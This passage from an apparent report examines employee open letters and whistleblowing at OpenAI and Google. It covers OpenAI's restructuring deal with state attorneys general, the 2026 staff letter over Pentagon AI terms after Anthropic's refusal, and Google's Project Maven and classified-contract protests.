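Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the accusations were thin. In the accompanying New York Times story, Kokotajlo gave one specific example, that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might be why the signers said so little. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had objected to FLI's pause letter, was more impressed. She said in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* that she had grown tired of open letters, but this one was not "particularly wishy-washy", because it dealt with accountability inside the companies.

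### What became of the four demands

OpenAI had started to relax its non-disparagement terms before the letter came out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harshest language, as Platformer noted on the day the letter was published. Vox and the former employees who spoke to it deserve the credit for that change. The letter's signers wanted OpenAI to make it a lasting commitment and other companies to do the same.

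OpenAI's whistleblower hotline also came before the letter. OpenAI's 2025 reply to the coalition listed it among the changes made in the months after Altman's return. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee, made up largely of its own directors, a week before the letter. Neither gave staff what they had asked for. A company hotline does not lead to a regulator, and employees can't verify that it is anonymous. Later in 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which at least let outsiders read the rules.

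In August two of the signers, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They told him that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the next month, but a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026.

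SB 53 covers parts of the first two demands. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But the law protects only employees responsible for handling serious safety risks, and it does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. It therefore mostly leaves out the right to speak publicly, which the signers asked for in their last two demands.

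Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a serious danger from AI even if nobody has broken a law, closing the gap the signers had complained about.

It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Its signers kept campaigning, and one of the legislators they lobbied later wrote a law with some of the protections they wanted. But California was already debating AI safety when it appeared, and the scandal over exit agreements would have drawn attention to whistleblowers even without the letter.

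The letter had little visible effect inside OpenAI. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the safety of future, more general AI remained. He told Goldman that the departures had not been coordinated and were just "people sort of individually giving up". Because people left one at a time, OpenAI could absorb each departure, whereas in November 2023 the staff had all threatened to leave on the same day.

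### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a stated public goal against its shareholders' interests. The new company would take control of the business from the non-profit, which would own shares in the company and pay for work in health care, education and science.

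American states rely on their attorneys general to act when a charity's directors neglect their duty, because a charity has no shareholders to sue them and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to go to court. OpenAI had incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". OpenAI also had its headquarters and assets in California. A statute quoted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets there, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

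OpenAI therefore needed both Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California to accept its plan. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that it also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion funding round.

On 17 April 2025 a group called Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the two officials. More than 30 people signed, including ten former OpenAI employees, law professors, and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Two of the signatories, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also signed *A Right to Warn*. The organisers gave the letter to OpenAI's board only the following Tuesday, according to NBC DFW, and published it a day later.

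The signers argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. Building AGI, they said, was only one way to serve that purpose. They argued that directors would breach their duty if they gave up control over how OpenAI built and used AGI, and that no price could make up for the loss. They compared giving up that control to a non-profit devoted to nuclear safety selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

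They also told Bonta and Jennings that the plan would weaken the officials' power. An attorney general can act against a charity's directors for betraying its mission, but only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public goal, and they would rarely have a reason to. The signers asked the officials to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to stop the restructuring unless the non-profit kept control.

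An OpenAI spokesperson replied that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The organisers told Goldman that none of them did. The list was short and gave each person's name and dates at OpenAI, so anyone could check the claim.

### From the May reversal to the final terms

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI would remove the cap on investors' profits. All money above that cap had belonged to the non-profit.

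In a follow-up letter a week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the change might be "a step in the right direction" but explained why "control" could mean very little. A controlling shareholder can usually elect directors but can't manage the business. The directors the non-profit elected would still have to weigh profit against the mission, and so would any replacements. The group wanted the new company's founding document to put the mission first, and the attorneys general to have some way to enforce it.

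Jennings and Bonta agreed at the end of October not to oppose the restructuring, in return for a list of conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan:

| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit control | No | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
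| Oversight by the attorneys general | No | Yes, over the non-profit's remaining powers and 20 conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Not required | Required |
| AGI belongs to the non-profit | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI, and help it | Not mentioned | Kept as a principle, but not in the company's founding document |
| Non-profit's financial stake | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |

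The most important gain concerned the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024. The committee stays under the non-profit, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The non-profit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes over the agreement.

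The non-profit's other powers are weaker than they look. All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The conditions require only one more director to leave the company's board within a year. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. The non-profit's right to extra shares also gives it a financial reason to prefer speed when its mission might call for caution.

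Not For Private Gain judged the deal "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the original plan. That seems fair, since the signers saved a veto over dangerous releases but lost the profit cap and the claim to AGI, which might have been worth far more money.

### How much credit the letter deserves

OpenAI reversed course 18 days after the letter was sent, and ProMarket (2025) described the two events one after the other. But the Delaware Department of Justice had opened its review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his own investigation took a year and a half. The coalition of non-profits and labour groups had also petitioned Bonta on 9 April, and that month twelve former employees had asked a judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI could have meant any of these people by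 "civic leaders", and it might have reversed course in May without the letter.

The final terms are better evidence of influence than the May announcement. The letter's signers had asked that OpenAI keep its promise, in the OpenAI Charter, to help a careful rival. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got". The follow-up letter had asked for the mission to come first in the company's founding document, and it now does, but only for safety decisions. Jennings's outside lawyers and financial adviser could have thought of both points themselves. Still, Not For Private Gain probably did more to shape the terms than to start the negotiation, and the coalition, other former employees and the officials also deserve credit.

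### Writing to someone who can compel the company

*A Right to Warn* had to persuade the companies whose agreements were keeping employees quiet. Those companies would have gained little by giving their critics more freedom, and they lost nothing by staying silent. The 2025 letter had to persuade two officials rather than OpenAI itself. Both were already investigating the company, had a legal duty to protect its charitable purpose, and could take it to court while it was waiting for billions of dollars.

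This also changed the purpose of the signatures. Bonta and Jennings did not need 30,000 names, because the legal argument would have been just as strong with one. The former employees could describe what OpenAI had promised its staff, and the law professors' signatures made the legal argument harder to dismiss as amateur.

The drawback is that an official has other aims. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. The signers hadn't asked for any of this. They weren't parties to the agreement, so they couldn't reject the compromise, and if OpenAI breaks its terms, they can only ask the attorneys general to act.

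The same approach would work on few other AI companies. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, so no attorney general can enforce their missions in this way. People who want to restrain those companies would have to turn to another authority, such as a regulator or a legislature, or gather enough employees to threaten the company directly.

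## The February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

On 26 February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter asking both companies to refuse the terms on which the US military wanted to use their AI. Anthropic had already refused those terms. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signers didn't threaten to resign. The organisers checked signatures more carefully than those of most letters about AI, and told readers when the checks failed. On 27 February, OpenAI made its own deal with the military, and it tightened part of that deal three days later.

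### Anthropic's two refusals

The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of that use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no human directly oversees a weapon's decision to strike.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with killing. Anthropic couldn't see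 how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering industry, to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats were inconsistent, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

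Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

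### Two laws and two courts

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The table draws on the California order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
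|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the department by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

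In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Washington majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that using Claude was a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Because the two cases rest on different laws, Anthropic could win in one court and still be shut out under the other law. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full Washington court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

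Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions. The staff letter asked Google and OpenAI to take a similar risk.

### What the signers wanted

The signers wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They asked the leaders to "continue to refuse" permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The word "continue" implies that neither company had yet given that permission.

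The signatories also explained why they were publishing a list. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would yield, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This is an unusually clear argument for common knowledge. An engineer at Google who objected could now see that people at OpenAI objected too, and each company's managers could see both groups.

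The list of signers grew quickly. *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition supporting the letter, counted more than 330 on 27 February. A day later, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand.

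But the department was bargaining with executives, and a list of staff gave Google's executives only indirect evidence of what OpenAI's executives would do. The list also left out other suppliers. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and Elon Musk's xAI later accepted terms like those Anthropic had refused. A joint refusal by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had some force, because Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", presumably wanted the best models. But the signers couldn't bring one about, and they didn't say what they would do if their employers gave in.

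### How the organisers checked signatures

The organisers described their system on the letter's website. It had four steps:

1. Signers showed that they worked at Google or OpenAI, using a work email address or a form that required a login.
2. The organisers reviewed proof of employment by hand.
3. They removed duplicates.
4. They let people sign anonymously, and deleted those signers' personal data within 24 hours.

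A single person did the human reviewing.

The first step, confirmation by work email, would have stopped nearly all the forgeries that embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in 2023, because signing as Sam Altman would have required access to an OpenAI account. It is less reliable for telling staff from contractors. The organisers could delete their own copy of an address, but a company can still search its mail system for the confirmation message. Signers who feared their employer therefore had a reason to offer other proof.

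Reviewing proof by hand helps those people, but it depends on the reviewer spotting doctored badges or payslips. With only one reviewer, fewer people learn who signed, but nobody catches the reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier volunteer-run petition supporting Scott Alexander, two organisers consulted each other about doubtful names. A second reviewer who saw only the doubtful cases for the 2026 letter would have learned just a few signers' identities.

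### Anonymity and later checks

The 24-hour rule protected signers from courts, employers and governments as well as from careless leaks, because no one can obtain a record that no longer exists. In 1960, senators could press Linus Pauling for his helpers' names because he had kept his files. The organisers of the 2026 letter had no such records to hand over after one day.

Nobody can audit the anonymous signatures afterwards. If a critic claimed that a fifth of them were invented, the organisers could reply only that they had checked. Readers could still contact the people who had signed by name, but that would do little to verify the others. An anonymous signer who changed their mind might also struggle to withdraw, because they could not prove which entry was theirs.

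Deletion also makes duplicates harder to find. Suppose an engineer signs anonymously using a work email address on Thursday, then signs again on Sunday using a photo of a badge, either having forgotten the first signature or hoping to be counted twice. The organisers can't match the two because they have already deleted the details from Thursday.

One remedy would be to keep a hash of each address, a code that a computer can calculate from the address but can't easily turn back into it. The same address always gives the same code, so a repeat would show up. But a company could still identify signers from plain hashes, because it has a list of its employees' addresses and could calculate every code within seconds. To prevent this, the organisers would need to mix a secret key into the calculation and destroy the key when signing closed.

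Before deleting anything, the organisers could also have asked a lawyer or journalist to contact a random sample of anonymous signers, publish how many confirmed, and keep no notes. Because signatures arrived over several days and the organisers deleted the data daily, the auditor would have had to draw part of the sample each day. Most volunteers could not manage that much work in the middle of a news story, but it would have given readers better evidence than the organisers' word.

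### The published errors

The organisers logged two kinds of mistake. An outsider exploited a bug in the site to sign as "You guys are letting China Win", and the organisers removed the entry in under ten minutes. They had also counted two people twice.

That makes three surplus entries, or about 0.3 percent of 900. Bill Ripple's team removed almost the same share from its list of climate scientists in 2019, after readers found Mickey Mouse on it. Ripple's critics could present that find as something his team had missed or hidden, whereas the letter's organisers themselves disclosed what the China entry was, how it got in and how long it lasted.

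Publishing errors also deserves some trust because it goes slightly against the organisers' interests. Organisers who wanted to inflate their total would be unlikely to admit that they had counted people twice. Readers can also see from a log which step failed. The outsider got around the login through faulty software, which needs a different fix from a forged badge.

But a log can list only the errors somebody noticed. The China entry was a slogan in a column of names, so any reader would have spotted it. Someone who used the same bug to sign anonymously or under an ordinary name might never have been caught. Readers would have needed to know how long the bug was open and whether the organisers rechecked everyone who signed in that period.

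### Amazon's list of job titles

An earlier letter by Amazon employees had gone further in keeping its signers anonymous. In late November 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff campaign group, published a letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, that listed its signers by job title, without names. The signers wanted all data centres to run on new, local renewable energy, working groups of non-managers with a say over AI and layoffs, and no AI for "violence, surveillance, or mass deportation".

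The page later showed 1,235 Amazon signers, and 4,034 outsiders who were sensibly listed on a separate statement of support. The organisers said they would add signatories "after verification" but didn't explain on the list how they verified anyone.

Job titles are a poor compromise between anonymity and verification. "SDE II", a grade of software engineer, appears repeatedly, and a reader can't tell fifty engineers from one engineer who signed fifty times. Other entries read "Driver", "Associate" or "Employee". Several delivery drivers gave the name of a subcontractor, so they may not legally be Amazon employees. Some senior signers gave a title and department so specific that a manager could probably guess who they were. They lost some anonymity, but outsiders still couldn't check their signatures.

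The small share of employees who signed also weakened the letter. In *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, Paoli (2025) compared the list with a workforce of about 1.53 million, which means roughly one employee in 1,240 signed. Amazon told Paoli that the claim it had abandoned its climate goals was "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. The company had announced about 14,000 job cuts in October, which may explain why people withheld their names. Even with better verification, so few signers would not have threatened Amazon, particularly when their demands covered its energy supply, its staffing and several of its largest customers.

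The Google and OpenAI letter let people sign by name or anonymously, so at least part of the list could be checked. It concerned two uses of AI and one negotiation, and readers could soon see whether either company had conceded.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Soon after the letter, on 27 February, Altman said OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). That afternoon he told a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was taking shape, and OpenAI concluded it hours after Trump's order against Anthropic (Goldman, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

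OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it quotes lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. One sentence bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

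OpenAI answered that technical controls would enforce its limits. The models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI would also operate the safeguards and involve staff with security clearance. It said the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so the department couldn't loosen them later. The technical controls are a fair point against Anthropic's approach, since a company that runs the safeguards may notice abuses that Anthropic had no means of seeing. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's account on trust because it had released only fragments of the contract, as The Intercept (2026) complained in March.

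On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the military from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the first version mentioned only "private information", which would have left purchased location and browsing records available. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

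The revision did not change the terms on weapons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote on X that the revision was a significant improvement on surveillance but "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to". The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave open to dispute whether the terms cover Americans whose data the military collects while looking for someone else.

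Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to staff. Six months later, the full contract was still not public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the military's AI contracts that reporters obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment.

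Another document contained a request for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and both sides say the phrase is not in any current contract. That may well be true, but the version that would settle it is unpublished. OpenAI maintained in September that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

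### How much the staff changed

The letter failed in its main aim, since OpenAI reached a separate deal within about a day of the letter's publication. Fortune (2026) reported that Google followed in April with a contract for "any lawful purpose". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that the companies had "let the administration play them off against one another", as the signers had warned.

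The letter is more likely to have influenced the revision of 2 March. Many OpenAI employees had signed it, and one researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Altman and two colleagues, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak, spent the following days trying to calm staff, according to The Information. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left too many questions open and backed the new terms, The Decoder reported.

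But customers were also complaining and uninstalling ChatGPT, Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and Altman was answering questions from the public on X. All of this happened over one weekend, so the staff's effect can't be separated from the customers'. The letter also came before the deal, and anger at the deal probably influenced Altman more than a request he had already failed to meet.

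Altman's explanations don't mention the letter. He told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and said publicly that he wanted to make the surveillance point clear because "there was so much focus on this". He had reason to blame haste and poor communication, since admitting that staff had forced a change would invite them to try again.

On 3 March, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He added that staff might think one military strike good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", a source told ABC News in a story carried by The Pulse of NH as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

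OpenAI conceded the part that was easiest for it. The department insisted that it had never intended to spy on Americans, so it could accept a sentence saying so. To get a firm ban on autonomous weapons, OpenAI would have had to ask for a limit that the department had just punished Anthropic for demanding.

Some support for Anthropic continued after the negotiation ended. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on 13 March. The organisers had deleted the anonymous signers' details by then, so they could not have used the full list to recruit for the brief.

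## Google staff against military contracts, 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse work for the US military. In 2018 nearly 5,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In April 2026, two months after hundreds of their colleagues backed Anthropic in "We Will Not Be Divided", more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work the same day. Both lists consisted of employees, so doubtful names can't explain why only the first campaign succeeded.

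### The campaign against Project Maven

The Defense Department started Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video its drones collected. Google's software flagged images for people to review, and the company described it as "for non-offensive uses only" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

The fullest account of the protest is Kim and Tarnoff's *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, an interview with an organiser who used the pseudonym Kim. Staff began objecting around September 2017. They went first to human resources, the ethics compliance team and Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business. When that had no effect, they described the project on the company's internal social network, and the strong response encouraged them to write an open letter to Pichai. The letter had a hundred signatures that night and a thousand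 within a day.

At a company-wide meeting the next day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being allowed to ask was the voice they had, and that few companies would permit it. Kim thought this was true but tone deaf. Another five or six hundred people signed that day.

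The signers wanted Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They all received updates inviting them to join one of several small groups, much as antislavery organisers had used petitions to find volunteers. One group kept a record of colleagues who resigned over Maven. Another submitted questions to every company-wide meeting and got other employees to vote them to the top. A third posted jokes about the project every day on Google's internal meme site, and Kim told Tarnoff that executives began using the memes to measure discontent.

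By mid-May about a dozen people were resigning, according to a Gizmodo report that Gray cites. Kim and Tarnoff put the number at "dozens" in their introduction, without giving a breakdown.

Workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft joined the protest in April by signing a petition. In May the academics Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman published an open letter through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warning of a "dangerous alliance" between technology companies and one country's military. Its signers included Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google co-founder Larry Page. Kim said the letter had a "massive effect" because it gave the staff expert support and put pressure on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who held a senior AI post at Google.

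Google's executives also damaged their own case. Greene had told staff that Maven was a one-off project worth $9 million. On 12 April the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work and part of Google's effort to win JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud contract. Employees later learned that Google expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year. Kim thought the loss of trust hurt the executives as much as anything the organisers did.

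On 1 June Greene announced that Google would not seek another Maven contract. The decision surprised the organisers, some of whom had been getting discouraged. Later that month Google published its first AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

That was less than the staff had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and the principles ruled out some weapons but not military work in general. Still, Google had given up a growing line of business because its employees objected, which few letters to AI companies have achieved since.

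### How long the victory lasted

The protest changed who built Maven but did not stop it. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and the programme has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

Google's restraint lasted a few years. In October 2018 it dropped out of the JEDI competition, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud services to the Israeli government in a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google did not have to change its principles for either deal, because they ruled out designing weapons but not selling computing power to an army.

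On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher at the time, recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he pointed out on an internal channel that the two statements could not both be true.

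The pledges had lasted six years and eight months, a long time for the result of a staff petition. But Google had written the principles itself, and nobody outside the company could enforce them. Google's employees could only complain, whereas California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the conditions it accepted in 2025.

The old wording might not have stopped the 2026 contract. Google could have argued that injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model such as Gemini, even if an officer uses it to choose targets. The 2018 petition asked for a broader promise, which would have been harder to evade.

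### The letter and the contract

By spring 2026, three million Pentagon staff had access to Gemini for unclassified work, and Google was negotiating to put it on classified networks. The letter's organisers said Google had proposed terms barring domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses".

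The signers thought Google's proposed limits would not work. The Pentagon cuts its classified networks off from the public internet, so Google would be unable to see how anyone used its models there. They therefore asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for now. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed. Two-thirds of the signers allowed the organisers to publish their names, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

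Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 12:10 p.m. Washington time on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That was about four hours later if the source meant Eastern time, or seven if Pacific. Turner found out shortly before midnight in a Signal group chat, and says Google never announced the deal to staff.

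The agreement amended an existing contract and lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The text says the technology "is not intended for", and should not be used for, mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* describes this as a ban, but also quotes a clause under which Google cannot "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, legal experts say the limits impose no obligation that Google could enforce.

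Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had welcomed OpenAI's revised wording on surveillance, told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even that guarantee. Bullock read the deal as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful use. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so its guarantee might be weaker than it looked.

The signers object that Google can't see what happens on a classified network. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, which doesn't address that objection. Google could also point out that other companies have classified agreements, but that wouldn't address it either. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Department of War named eight companies with such agreements on 1 May.

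### Resignations and a union

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand names by early May, and that some colleagues still had not heard of it or of the contract.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, also resigned that month. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* quotes Mayrhofer's explanation: "I am a pacifist." Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

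Liguori then made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that barred staff from ever disparaging the company, and criticised the company anyway. In early November a Google executive told British staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it, as Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Former OpenAI staff had demanded much the same in *A Right to Warn*. Dropping the clause was a smaller concession for Google than giving up a military contract, and suing a young mother over her objections to war would have looked terrible.

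DeepMind's London staff are also trying to form a union, partly over Project Nimbus and partly over the Pentagon deal. Computer Weekly reported that 98 percent of those voting in April backed a request for recognition, but that only members of the Communication Workers Union took part. The result therefore shows little about staff who had not joined the union. Google likewise told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

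On 20 May the company refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the unions would represent. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by December a vote of the 1,200 London staff was approaching.

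The organisers want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday. British law partly supports the company's argument, because a union recognised through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The staff could therefore win their vote and still have no formal say over military contracts.

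But they would find it easier to organise a strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and their makers "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. A credible threat to strike would give DeepMind's staff some of the leverage that OpenAI's employees had in November 2023.

### Why the results differed

Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed roughly 85,000 people in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the second protest was smaller still as a share of the workforce.

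| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures when Google decided | nearly 5,000 | about 600 |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | about 6% | about 0.3% |
| Time from first press reports of the letter to the decision | about two months | a few hours |
| Reported value of the contract | $9 million, expected to reach $250 million a year | up to $200 million |

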